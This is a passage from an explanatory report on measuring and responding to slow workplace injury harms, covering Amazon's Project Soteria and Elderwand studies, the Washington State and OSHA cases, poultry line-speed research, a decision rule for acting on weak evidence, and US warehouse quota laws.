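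This design also requires more recorded injuries than detecting a rise does. Detecting a 20% rise by comparing one period with an earlier one takes about 320 expected injuries in each period. Injury counts at the comparison sites also vary by chance, which raises the requirement to about 700 per group in each period. Comparing one warehouse that has 10 injuries a month with one other would take almost six years of records from before the robots arrived and as many from after. With ten warehouses in each group, seven months of records from before and seven from after would be enough.

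#### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, a rule or event changes conditions for some people but not for otherwise similar ones. Amazon's disciplinary system may provide one. According to the Senate HELP Committee, in jobs such as picking and packing the company automatically sends written warnings to the slowest 5% of workers. Workers just on either side of that cutoff are probably almost identical in speed and health, but only those inside it get a warning. If they have clearly more injuries over the next few weeks than those just outside it, the warning is the likely reason. Amazon lowered the cutoff to 3% in October 2020 and later raised it back to 5%, so a researcher with the company's records could also check whether any jump in injuries moved with the cutoff.

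#### Direct measurement of exposure

Researchers can also measure the strain itself by recording how often, how forcefully and in what posture people work. They compare the results with levels that have preceded injuries elsewhere. This takes days instead of years, but the link between the strain and the injury has to come from other studies.

### Project Soteria

In mid-March 2020, as the pandemic began, injuries at Amazon's warehouses suddenly fell to 40% below their 2019 level. For eight weeks that year, the company's injury rate was below the latest available industry average for the first time. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why and to keep injuries down.

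The team analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. If each data point was one worker's record for one week, the average worker appears in only nine or ten of the 28 weeks, which suggests high turnover. It examined 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled, customer demand, staffing, written warnings and earlier injuries. The team called this the first comprehensive causal analysis of injuries at Amazon.

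#### What the team found

Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the work rate, and the total weight workers lifted. People who had been hurt before were more likely to be hurt again.

At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness, and more than doubled after a second or final one. The team suggested that stress and fear of being fired caused the increase. It also concluded that Amazon's decision to pause these warnings in March 2020 had helped reduce injuries.

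Time off seemed to protect people. For an average full-time worker, every 15 additional hours of flexible time (vacation and other paid or unpaid time off) reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. When Amazon was apparently considering a cut in unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26, the team predicted that injury reporting would rise by 25%. The team's figures can't distinguish whether a day at home prevents an injury or only keeps it from being reported.

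#### The search for a faster safe rate

The team first recommended that Amazon keep the pause on warnings and give workers more time off. Senior managers rejected both proposals and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

By August 2020, the team was therefore calculating how fast people could work without raising the injury rate. It concluded that pickers at robotic warehouses could handle 341 items an hour, 21% more than the existing rate of 282, if Amazon made seven other changes to offset the extra speed. These included raising unpaid time off by more than 600% and filling every position, which meant 26% more staff than Amazon's operating standard at the time. The team found that packers could also work faster under similar conditions, but judged those conditions impractical for three common types of packing job.

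The plan also called for many more written warnings, although the same report linked warnings to injuries. Perhaps the team assumed that warnings were needed to get people to 341. Or perhaps some of the model's correlations weren't causal, in which case its "safe" rate could be badly wrong. The seven changes may also never have occurred together in the data, so nobody could have known whether the predicted balance would hold. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

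#### What managers did with the later proposals

In August 2020, the team also proposed warning only the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon made this change when it resumed warnings that October, but later reversed it.

Between April and June 2021, the team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50% among pickers who spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task. Their average rate initially dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. This is promising, but a three-month trial at one site can't prove much. If those pickers would normally have had 12 such injuries over three months, chance alone would produce six or fewer in about one in 20 trials. The team would also have needed to check whether injuries rose in the jobs the pickers rotated into. Amazon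 has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence connecting this to the trial.

In 2022, the team proposed slowing the robots by leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves reached a worker. Managers had another team examine the evidence and then dropped the proposal.

### What else changed in those months

The pandemic changed many things at once, and they didn't all push injuries in the same direction:

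| Change in 2020 | Timing | Likely effect on recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon stopped monitoring work rates | From early March | Lower |
| Amazon allowed unlimited unpaid time off | Early March to May 1 | Lower, through rest or fewer reports |
| Amazon paused automatic speed warnings | Late March to October | Lower |
| Workers may have avoided the on-site clinics | From March | Lower, but only on paper |
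| Amazon hired many new workers | During the pandemic | Higher, because new workers tend to get hurt more |
| Orders surged | During the pandemic | Higher, if each person handled more |

Workers could also have stayed home because they were older or in poor health, which would have left a sturdier workforce in the buildings.

Amazon apparently made the first three changes everywhere, so it had no unaffected warehouses for comparison. But unlimited time off ended on May 1, while the warnings stayed off until October. If injuries remained just as low in May and June, the unlimited time off was probably not the main reason for the drop. Amazon's yearly injury rate rose again in 2021, after the warnings resumed. This fits Soteria's account, but the rate would also have risen if workers had simply started going to the clinics again.

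The speed of the drop is also a little suspicious. Strain that takes months to build up shouldn't disappear in two weeks, whereas people can stop reporting pain overnight. But injuries also jump within a week during Amazon's big sales, so a sudden rest could reduce them just as quickly.

### Amazon's rebuttal

In April 2022, Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, asked Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Project Soteria. The team analyzed Soteria's data from May 2020 to March 2022 and concluded that the project's methods were flawed. It found no statistically significant causal link between faster work and injuries. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had injury rates almost half those of workers who averaged 100.

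To explain this, Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", which it defined as a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury. Less skilled workers might be both slower and easier to injure. Frailty is a standard term in statistics for differences in risk that the data don't explain, and the idea is a serious challenge to one of Soteria's findings, though the committee treats it as blaming the workers. If frail people work slowly, they will get more warnings and more injuries, even if no warning ever hurt anyone. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in October 2023 that Soteria had not properly controlled for other causes and that the pause in warnings had not been shown to reduce injuries.

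Core AI's own comparison has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 pickers all handle 250 items an hour until that pace injures the shoulders of ten of them, who then slow down to 100 items an hour. Anyone who compares speed and injuries on the same day will find every injury among the slow workers. One worker in Pennsylvania told the committee about an even larger drop, from 212 picks an hour to 55, after a shoulder injury. Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time with its data. It also had no data on the rates that managers expected, and conceded that people facing high targets might rush and get hurt more often.

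The two teams were partly answering different questions. Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, while Soteria proposed slowing the robots for everyone. A skilled, fast picker can be safer than a slow one, and both can still be safer when the shelves arrive less often. Workers' frailty also can't explain a large company-wide drop in injuries unless the mix of people at work changed, which it may have in the spring of 2020.

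Another internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, compared injuries and productivity from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation between the two at robotic warehouses for small and medium-sized items, but a weak one or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness called the study unreliable because it did not account for changes over time or how long workers had been in their jobs. Those are fair criticisms of a simple correlation, but the strong correlation did appear at sites where robots set the pace.

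Neither side's work can be fully checked. Amazon gave the committee only eight internal documents on these studies and none of the underlying data. The committee does make one strong point about timing. According to the documents, managers rejected Soteria's first proposals in 2020 because of the effect on operations, and the criticism of Soteria's methods came two years later.

An experiment could have done much to settle the dispute. Amazon could have introduced the gaps between shelves at ten randomly chosen robotic warehouses and compared them with ten others. If the gaps reduced injuries by 20%, about half a year of records before and after would probably have been enough to detect the effect. Core AI recommended against the slowdown trial and in favor of testing measures that wouldn't substantially reduce productivity. In 2023, Amazon tested one of these measures by holding short health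 and safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for workers in their first six months. It concluded that the additional meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

### The Washington State ruling

Washington's Department of Labor and Industries cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over strain on workers at three warehouses, in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. The department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* reports that 10 of the 12 processes inspectors examined in Kent created a serious hazard. The department classified the Kent violation as willful because it had already cited Amazon for similar ones.

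The state relied mainly on measurements of exposure. The state's outside experts visited the Kent warehouse in January 2022 (Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson, 2023, *Annex 4 Declaration of Drs. Harrison Rempel Adamson in Amazon v Sacks*). Inspectors put details of each job into formulas that estimate the risk of injury. The formulas assume an eight-hour day, so the inspectors thought the results understated the risk in Amazon's ten-hour shifts. Amazon's lawyer replied that the methods didn't allow for how much the work varies and that the inspectors had used them incorrectly.

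The measurements themselves were hard to get. The Chronicle reports that in August 2021 Amazon turned away a team that had come to DuPont with heart-rate monitors and wearable sensors. On an earlier visit, packages suddenly stopped reaching the worker a state ergonomist was watching, while others nearby kept working. Amazon said such pauses were normal and denied interfering.

After a trial that began in July 2023, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of Washington's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations in July 2024. According to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he found the state "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. He also concluded that Amazon had a robust safety program. The Washington Post's *Judge in Washington state dismisses safety violation allegations at Amazon* reports that the state had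 also not convinced him that Amazon could feasibly do more to eliminate or materially reduce the alleged hazards.

The state asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that it had never prosecuted a case with "even a remotely similar level of injuries". But a high injury rate for a whole building doesn't show which job is responsible. The board refused in October 2024 and gave no reasons in its order. The department said it would appeal to superior court, where a judge can decide the case again on the same evidence.

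The ruling was a defeat for the claim that Amazon's pace of work is hazardous, especially since Project Soteria's documents were among the trial exhibits. But the state had to prove its case job by job and show that a practical remedy existed. It could lose on either point even if the pace was injuring people, so the ruling is not scientific evidence that the pace is safe.

The federal strain cases ended without a decision about cause. OSHA withdrew most of its citations in the December 2024 settlement, but ISHN's *In first of its kind move OSHA settles with Amazon* reports that Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, over 90% of the proposed penalties. Amazon must also assess strain risks at each site, update the assessments at least yearly, and pilot engineering controls. The US Department of Labor described the agreement as requiring company-wide measures, and Amazon emphasized that it included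 no claim of wrongdoing on the withdrawn citations.

### Robots and injuries in manufacturing

The best evidence that robots can make work safer comes from factories. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. Economists usually estimate a zone's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later adopted. This avoids comparing factories that adopted robots with those that didn't, which could be misleading if factories automated because their work was dangerous.

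A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. EHS Today's *Industrial robots can reduce injuries* (2024) gives that increase as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. In an earlier version of the study, Gihleb and colleagues found a reduction of 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors that used few robots. That pattern is evidence that the robots caused the reduction, because a general improvement in local safety would probably have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

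Average injury rates can also fall because robots replace the people in the most dangerous jobs, even if the remaining jobs get no safer. The study's German data help address this problem because they follow the same people over time. In those data, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure led to a 4% decline in the physical intensity of people's jobs and a 5% decline in disability.

The benefits came with other harm that an injury log would not record. American zones with more robots had significantly more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems, although the German data showed no significant effect on mental health.

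VoxDev, a website about development economics, describes newer research in which robots also improved workplace safety in Chinese cities. But in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, an article for the International Federation of Robotics, a robot industry group, researchers warn against generalizing. They say the benefit applies only to industrial robots in manufacturing, under certain conditions, and that digital monitoring and management by algorithm may make work more intense.

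The factory and warehouse results may differ because the robots took over different parts of the work. A welding robot does the dangerous task, while Amazon's shelf-carrying robots took over the walking and left people to do the reaching at a faster pace. The useful comparison is therefore between what workers physically do before and after automation, whatever the kind of robot.

### Line speed in poultry and pork plants

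Meat plants are a good place to test whether faster machines put more strain on workers, because line speed is a single number that the government regulates. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) gave some poultry plants waivers to process up to 175 birds a minute instead of 140. It then hired researchers to study the effect on workers, first in poultry plants and later in pork plants.

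According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025), the researchers collected data at 11 poultry plants and six pork plants. The team included Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson, the experts who had examined the Kent warehouse for Washington State. Workers wore sensors that measured muscle exertion and wrist movements, according to Faunalytics' *Most Chicken Slaughterhouse Workers At High Risk For Injury*.

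MEAT+POULTRY's *FSIS publishes new details on line speeds, worker safety risks* (2025) reports that researchers found an increased risk of musculoskeletal disorders for 81% of the poultry workers and 46% of the pork workers in the study. The risk depended more on the *piece rate*, the number of animals or parts each person handled per minute, than on a plant's overall line speed.

The difference between line speed and piece rate comes from staffing. If four people share a line of 140 birds a minute, each handles 35, which is the piece rate. At 175 birds a minute, the same four people handle almost 44 each, but adding a fifth person brings the piece rate back to 35. Some plants with faster lines had reduced the risk in roughly this way.

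Faunalytics' *Pig Slaughterhouses Put U.S. Workers At Risk* reports that in the pork plants, each additional unit per minute in piece rate raised the odds of being at high risk by 7%. Ten more units a minute would nearly double the odds. In a group where 46% are at high risk, that would raise the share to about 63%.

People drew opposite conclusions from this work. The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation* announced that line speed and worker safety were unrelated, while the headline of Safety+Health's *USDA* said that faster lines contribute to musculoskeletal disorders. Both are partly right. Speed does no additional harm if a plant hires enough people to keep the piece rate constant, but an inspector can check a speed limit more easily than the number of people at every station. Adding workers is harder in a robotic warehouse. When shelves come faster to a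 picker who works alone at a station, the work rate rises unless managers send some of the shelves elsewhere.

When FSIS published the results in January 2025, it extended the waivers to May 15 and kept the requirement that plants submit worker safety data. On March 17, the Department of Agriculture announced it would extend the waivers again, begin writing rules to allow faster lines, and stop requiring the safety data. It said research had confirmed no direct link between processing speed and workplace injuries. That statement leaves out the finding about piece rate. Without the safety data, it will be harder to learn whether plants add staff when they speed up their lines.

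### What measured exposure cannot prove

Sensors let the researchers identify dangerous jobs without waiting for anyone to become disabled. The results also didn't depend on workers' willingness to report pain, which matters because 32% of the pork workers who had been in pain hadn't told their supervisors. Turnover also affects the results less, because a sensor can record the strain on someone who started last week.

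But workers can be exposed to a risk without being injured. The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry Slaughter Establishment Injury Rates 2017-2023* states the poultry result as more than 80% of workers reporting that they worked in pain. This seems to confuse the 81% at increased risk with the smaller share who had pain. EHS Today reports that 40% had moderate to severe work-related pain during the previous year.

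Pain was no more common at the poultry plants with faster lines. That fits the conclusion that line speed isn't the main factor, but it would also happen if workers in pain quit sooner at the faster plants. A survey of current workers can't distinguish between these explanations. The California analysis compares recorded injuries at plants with and without waivers. It covers more plants but has all the problems of injury logs.

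The threshold for risky exposure comes from earlier studies of other workers, whose jobs may differ from the new one, as Amazon argued in Washington. Measurements also can't show that a particular worker's injury came from the job. A single measurement can't show that automation raised the strain, because the old job may have been just as bad. To show that, someone has to record the same movements before the robots arrive, or at similar stations that don't have them yet. A warehouse that recorded these movements in the month before installation and the month after would know within weeks whether the new job was harder on workers' arms, but not how many workers it would injure.

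## Deciding to slow or stop the system

An injury count can take years to become convincing, so managers often have to decide whether to slow a system while the evidence is still weak. Workers may be getting hurt while managers wait, but slowing the system may mean giving up output to prevent a harm that doesn't exist.

### A rule for acting on weak evidence

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *H* the harm that slowing down would avoid if it is real, and *C* the cost of slowing down. Slowing down is worthwhile when:

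p × H > C

*H* and *C* have to cover the same period and use the same unit, which usually means putting a price on injuries. Dividing *C* by *H* gives the break-even probability, above which managers should act.

The figures in this example are invented. A warehouse normally has 10 injuries a month, and managers suspect that a new quota has raised the average to 12. They value avoiding an injury at $40,000, including the worker's pain and lost earnings, so *H* is $80,000 a month. Going back to the old quota would cost $30,000 a month, which makes the break-even probability 37.5%.

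Suppose the managers start out thinking there is a 25% chance that the quota has raised injuries by 20%, and a 75% chance that it has changed nothing. Slowing down would then avoid an expected $20,000 of harm a month, less than it costs, so they keep the quota and watch the counts. A month with 12 injuries is about 1.2 times as probable if the average is 12 as if it is 10, so each such month multiplies the odds of real harm by about 1.2. If every month has exactly 12 injuries, the probability rises like this:

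| Months with the new quota | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the harm is real | 25% | 37% | 41% | 51% | 76% | 87% |

The managers should restore the old quota after month 4, when there have been about eight extra injuries. Waiting for the planned 16-month test would raise that to about 32. The test limits how often chance alone causes a false alarm, but it doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. After six months, the warehouse has had 72 injuries, compared with an expected 60. That difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but harm is already more likely than not.

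The starting probability strongly affects when managers act. Managers who began at 10% instead of 25% would act after month 9. They should base the starting probability on evidence gathered elsewhere, such as sensor measurements of the same job or injuries at sites that already have the quota.

The result also depends on whose costs the managers count. If they include only the $12,000 the company pays for a typical injury, *H* falls to $24,000 a month, and even certainty of harm wouldn't justify spending $30,000. Fines add little to the company's costs. The Senate HELP Committee notes that OSHA can fine an employer just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and that OSHA's proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000. The rule helps managers act when they are unsure whether a harm is real, but the number of injuries a company may accept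 in exchange for output should be set by a constraint, such as a legal limit.

#### When the harm cannot be reversed

Permanent injuries raise *H*. Suppose one in four of the extra injuries is permanent, and the managers value avoiding a permanent injury at $200,000. The average value of avoiding an injury rises to $80,000, *H* doubles to $160,000 a month, and the break-even probability falls to about 19%. Managers who start with a probability of 25% should then restore the old quota without waiting for even one month's count.

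In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and people expect better information, the option they can undo has extra value. Managers who restore the old quota and later learn that the new one was harmless can raise it again, having lost only some output. If they keep the new quota and learn that it was harmful, they can't undo the damage to workers' shoulders. It is therefore usually better to slow the system while waiting for evidence. The same argument supports continuing if slowing down is the irreversible step, for instance because a plant would lose its only customer and close.

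Nearly all the harm from a thinning pipe comes at the end of its life, so waiting a year to act does little harm while the wall is thick. But once the plant can no longer get and fit a new pipe before the old one fails, only lowering the pressure or shutting the line can prevent a burst. After every measurement, an engineer should therefore recalculate the last date on which the plant can order a new pipe and still fit it in time.

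### Project Elderwand

Amazon had to make a decision like this around 2021, when an internal team studied how repeated picking affects the lower back. A Senate committee described the study in its 2024 report, but its account has gaps because it obtained only one undated document from the team.

The team estimated that pickers in robotic warehouses should pick no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, the top of a range that began at 1,690. Allowing for two half-hour breaks, the upper limit is about 216 items an hour. Pickers were averaging 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000. Another internal document mentions earlier research that suggested a similar limit of 1,900.

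According to the team, a limit of 1,940 items would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The number of items would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team may have assumed that risk is proportional to the number of items. It also estimated that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are percentages of the existing risk, removing 458 items would reduce it by only 3% or 4%. In 2020, Project Soteria's team had calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour without more injuries if several other changes were made. So there was reason to suspect harm, but it was very uncertain how much a limit would help.

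#### The proposed breaks

Amazon already had a program called Mind & Body Moments, which interrupts workers once an hour with a 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe. The Elderwand team proposed using the same software to enforce the limit. The software would track each picker's rate and, if the picker was on pace to exceed 1,940 items, stop assigning work until the picker took a break. At the average speed, these breaks would have totaled about an hour and three-quarters per shift.

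The team warned of "a huge operational impact" if Amazon introduced this at 25 sites at once, and recommended a smaller "pre-pilot" first. The pre-pilot would test how much the breaks disrupted operations and whether they had bad effects on workers or customers. The team acknowledged that the sample would be too small to show whether injuries fell. Amazon approved the pre-pilot but never adopted the limit.

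#### What the two sides dispute

The committee and Amazon agree that the company studied the problem, tested break software and chose not to continue with it. They disagree about what the test showed and why the company didn't continue. In its public reply, Amazon doesn't dispute the figure of 1,940.

The committee concludes that Amazon put productivity first. It points out that the team planned the pre-pilot to measure disruption, and that if the software didn't work, Amazon could have lowered the rates it expected from pickers. The inference is reasonable, but the committee cites no document in which a manager gives cost as the reason for rejecting the limit.

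Amazon replies that it ran the pilot to learn whether forced breaks slowed the pace of work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and that the breaks proved ineffective. Its lawyers had given the committee a more specific explanation, quoting a witness from the trial in Washington State who said the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. If so, the pickers never worked under the limit, and the test couldn't show whether the limit prevents back injuries.

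The number of items each picker handled during the test would do much to resolve this, but Amazon gave the committee no data from the test. The manager who, according to Amazon's lawyers, led Elderwand testified to not knowing whether the company had carried out the pre-pilot.

Amazon also argues that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, and that deliveries sped up because it moved products closer to customers, not because it pushed people harder. This is a fair reply to the claim that fast delivery must injure workers. But a parcel can arrive sooner without any picker handling more items an hour, so the trend doesn't test the limit.

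Amazon has made other changes, including software that directs workers to pick and stow between shoulder and mid-thigh height. Amazon says the software has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%. It also kept the 30-second prompts, which it had approved for more than 450 sites by 2021, although they had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders, according to an internal document.

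#### What the limit might have cost

Some more invented figures show why the method of slowing down matters. Suppose 100 full-time pickers have six strain injuries a year, and the limit prevents 19.1% of them, or about 1.1. If pickers stand idle during the forced breaks, the warehouse needs 24 more pickers to handle the same number of items. At $50,000 each, they cost about $1.2 million a year, or more than $1 million per injury avoided. Few managers would accept that, even if they were certain the limit worked.

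But pickers who reach the limit could do a different job for the rest of the shift. If this costs $100,000 a year in training and lost speed, the cost per injury avoided falls below $90,000. It would be lower still if managers also counted pain that isn't recorded in the injury log. Before rejecting a limit as too expensive, managers should work out the cheapest way to meet it.

### Arrangements that make action likelier

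A team at Amazon had already identified a risk and estimated a limit, so detecting possible harm was no longer the difficulty. Managers can prepare for this by deciding beforehand what will trigger a response and who will be responsible for it.

#### Limits fixed in advance

People who set a limit after seeing the results can adjust it to fit those results. Chevron lowered its alert thickness for a pipe at Richmond when the pipe had thinned almost to that limit. NASA similarly came to accept departures from its own standards, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance.

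Medical researchers often set a limit on harm before a trial begins. The Women's Health Initiative tested a combination of estrogen and progestin on more than 16,000 American women. In 2002, the researchers stopped that trial about three years early because the number of breast cancers had crossed the preset limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Women taking the hormones had about eight more breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women, too few for any one doctor to notice. The case shows that a fixed limit can stop a slow harm, but not how often it works better than a decision made at the time.

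Amazon, by contrast, says it bases its expectations on what a site's team accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. That can show the pace most people manage that week, but not whether their backs can tolerate it for ten years. A target set this way can also keep rising. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries suggested that Amazon instead set a safe pace of work for each process.

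A useful limit includes both a number and a planned response. For example, managers could agree that if the running total on the warehouse's injury chart reaches 15, they will return the quota to last year's level within a week and keep it there until someone has explained the rise.

#### Authority outside production

One Amazon employee's job was to recommend ways to prevent injuries across a region of the company's network. The employee told the Senate committee that senior warehouse managers laughed at the employee's warning that the pace was a hazard and replied that "the pace is what it is". A safety officer with the authority to lower the quota would not have had to persuade them.

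In the hormone trial, an independent monitoring board recommended stopping. Experimental evidence also suggests that outside authority reduces workplace injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. This is only indirect evidence for having a safety officer who can slow a line on any day, because an inspector comes once. The officer may also not use that authority without a boss who isn't responsible for output.

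#### A route for outsiders' complaints

Neighbors noticed the Twin Oaks leak well before Sunoco did, but the company treated their complaints mostly as separate events. A better system would put every complaint on one map and report any cluster to someone who can shut down the pipeline.

Amazon has several channels for its own employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous ethics line and an app called Dragonfly. Amazon says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app in 2023, but it does not say how many were about the work rate or led to a lower rate.

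Complaints to public agencies can start an investigation. In 2015, for example, a complaint led OSHA to inspect the Robbinsville warehouse. To learn whether complaints also reduce slow harm, someone would have to compare similar sites with and without a good complaint system.

#### A recorded reason for each dismissed warning

The best evidence for requiring written reasons comes from medicine. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial at 47 American medical practices to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics don't help. In some practices, software prompted doctors to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record. The rate of unnecessary prescriptions in those practices fell from 23% to 5%. It also fell in the comparison group, from 24% to 13%, and the researchers attributed a reduction of about 7 percentage points to the justifications.

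The effect could be larger or smaller for a plant manager dismissing a corrosion warning than for a doctor with a patient in the room. A written reason also lets later readers check whether it still holds. A one-page record of who rejected Elderwand's limit, on what evidence, and when Amazon would reconsider could have settled most of the dispute with the Senate committee.

### What American law requires

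#### Reporting deaths and strains

An American employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. These duties apply only if the death occurs within 30 days of a work-related incident, or the other outcomes within 24 hours of one. Shoulder surgery after two years of picking usually won't meet that test.

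Even an injury with a definite date can fall outside the 24-hour reporting requirement. One Amazon worker told the Senate committee about falling when a mat slid and having spinal surgery two years later. The hospital admission came too long after the fall to require a report.

Employers record qualifying strains in their injury logs. A large warehouse sends its figures for the year to OSHA by March 2 of the next year, so a strain from January 2026 may not reach the agency until March 2027. The law allows this delay, which is partly why slow harm is harder for regulators to detect.

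#### The repealed ergonomics standard

OSHA issued a national ergonomics standard in November 2000. It required employers to respond when a worker reported a musculoskeletal disorder and the job posed enough risk, for example from repetition or force. OSHA estimated that the standard would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and produce benefits of $9.1 billion. Business groups expected much higher costs.

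Congress repealed the standard in March 2001, before employers had to comply, and President George W. Bush signed the repeal. The law that Congress used also prevents OSHA from issuing a substantially similar standard unless Congress authorizes one.

OSHA has since relied on the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* (2023) describes citations under this clause at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York. Without a standard, the agency has to prove in each case that the hazard is real and serious, that the employer or its industry recognized it, and that a feasible remedy exists.

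Some states go further. California's ergonomics rule, in force since 1997, applies once two workers doing identical work have had repetitive motion injuries within 12 months. A doctor must have diagnosed the injuries, and the job must be their main cause. The limit is fixed in advance, and a large warehouse would reach it very quickly.

#### Fixing a hazard during an appeal

The law can also decide whether workers bear the risk or their employer pays for a fix while a safety dispute is pending. If an employer contests a federal citation in good faith, it generally doesn't have to fix the alleged hazard until the case ends. Washington State can require changes sooner. GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023) reports that Amazon argued the state's rule violated its right to due process, and that a federal judge ruled against the company in March 2023.

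Sixteen months later, a state judge dismissed the citations. Washington's rule can therefore make an employer pay for changes that a judge later finds the state had no basis to demand. The federal rule can leave workers exposed to a real hazard for as long as the case lasts, and is harder to justify when the possible injuries are permanent.

#### The 2024 federal settlement

In December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled ten cases that were due to go to trial the following month. Amazon accepted only one citation, which concerned the handling of televisions at a warehouse in Illinois.

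According to the US Department of Labor, the agreement requires Amazon to give each site an ergonomics lead, who assesses the jobs there and puts feasible controls in place. Amazon must also offer employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The company and OSHA meet twice a year to discuss injury trends and pilot projects, and OSHA can inspect the sites it cited and go to court if Amazon breaks the agreement. These terms include some of the arrangements that make action more likely, but the department's summary mentions no limit on the work rate.

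The settlement's two-year term is due to end in December 2026. The settlement didn't affect a separate investigation by federal prosecutors in New York into whether Amazon had hidden its true injury rates. OSHA will continue to inspect warehouses in any case. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026) reports that in August the agency extended its warehouse inspection program for five years.

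#### State quota laws

California passed the first law on warehouse quotas in 2021. *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues, lists five states that followed: New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut. These laws require large warehouses to give workers a written description of any quota and the penalty for missing it. They also forbid quotas that prevent workers from taking meal breaks or using the restroom. An employer that discloses its quota and allows these breaks can meet most of the requirements even if the quota injures people.

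CalMatters' *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports that the state received 168 complaints in 2022, when the law covered more than 1,100 workplaces. By June 2024, officials had made nearly 100 site visits. That month the state announced $5,901,700 in fines against Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written quotas. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports that the total came from 59,017 violations at $100 each.

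Amazon appealed. It had argued that it didn't need a quota system because it evaluates workers against their peers. The labor commissioner said her office had offered employers a chance to correct their practices and that Amazon "declined to engage", according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

Connecticut's law addresses the argument about peers. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in March 2026 and that it took effect that July. The law counts a ranking of workers against one another as a quota, and prohibits quotas based only on such a ranking. That would rule out the simplest kind of ratchet. Employers also may not set a standard for total output over any period shorter than the workday, so a picker who slows down for an hour has time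 to catch up. Fines start at $1,000 and reach $3,000 for a third violation. Sarchet and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear whether the fines are for each worker or in total. For a warehouse with 1,000 workers, the first fine could be $1,000 or $1 million.

#### New York's law and the investigation at JFK8

New York has a second law that deals directly with strain. It took effect in June 2025 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, according to Holmes and Deker's *New York Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act Approved*. The version the governor signed, published in the New York State Senate's *Injury reduction program*, requires a qualified ergonomist to evaluate each job for risks such as rapid pace, repetition and bending. The employer must update the evaluation every year, and make a new one within 30 days if a new process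 could increase the risk. The employer must also keep records of the steps it takes, and give workers a schedule for the correction if fixing a problem will take more than 30 days.

Legislators amended the law in early 2025, but Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 789* shows that the new wording still lists pace as a risk factor. An inspector can therefore ask for the evaluation of a job without first proving that the job has injured anyone.

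On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked New York State to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). In early November, the state's labor department opened an investigation of JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. Open Society Foundations, which supports the union's campaign, reported the investigation in December in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* and presented it as a result of that campaign. The investigation will have to determine whether Amazon has, as workers there say, sidestepped the state's quota law and ignored its injury law.

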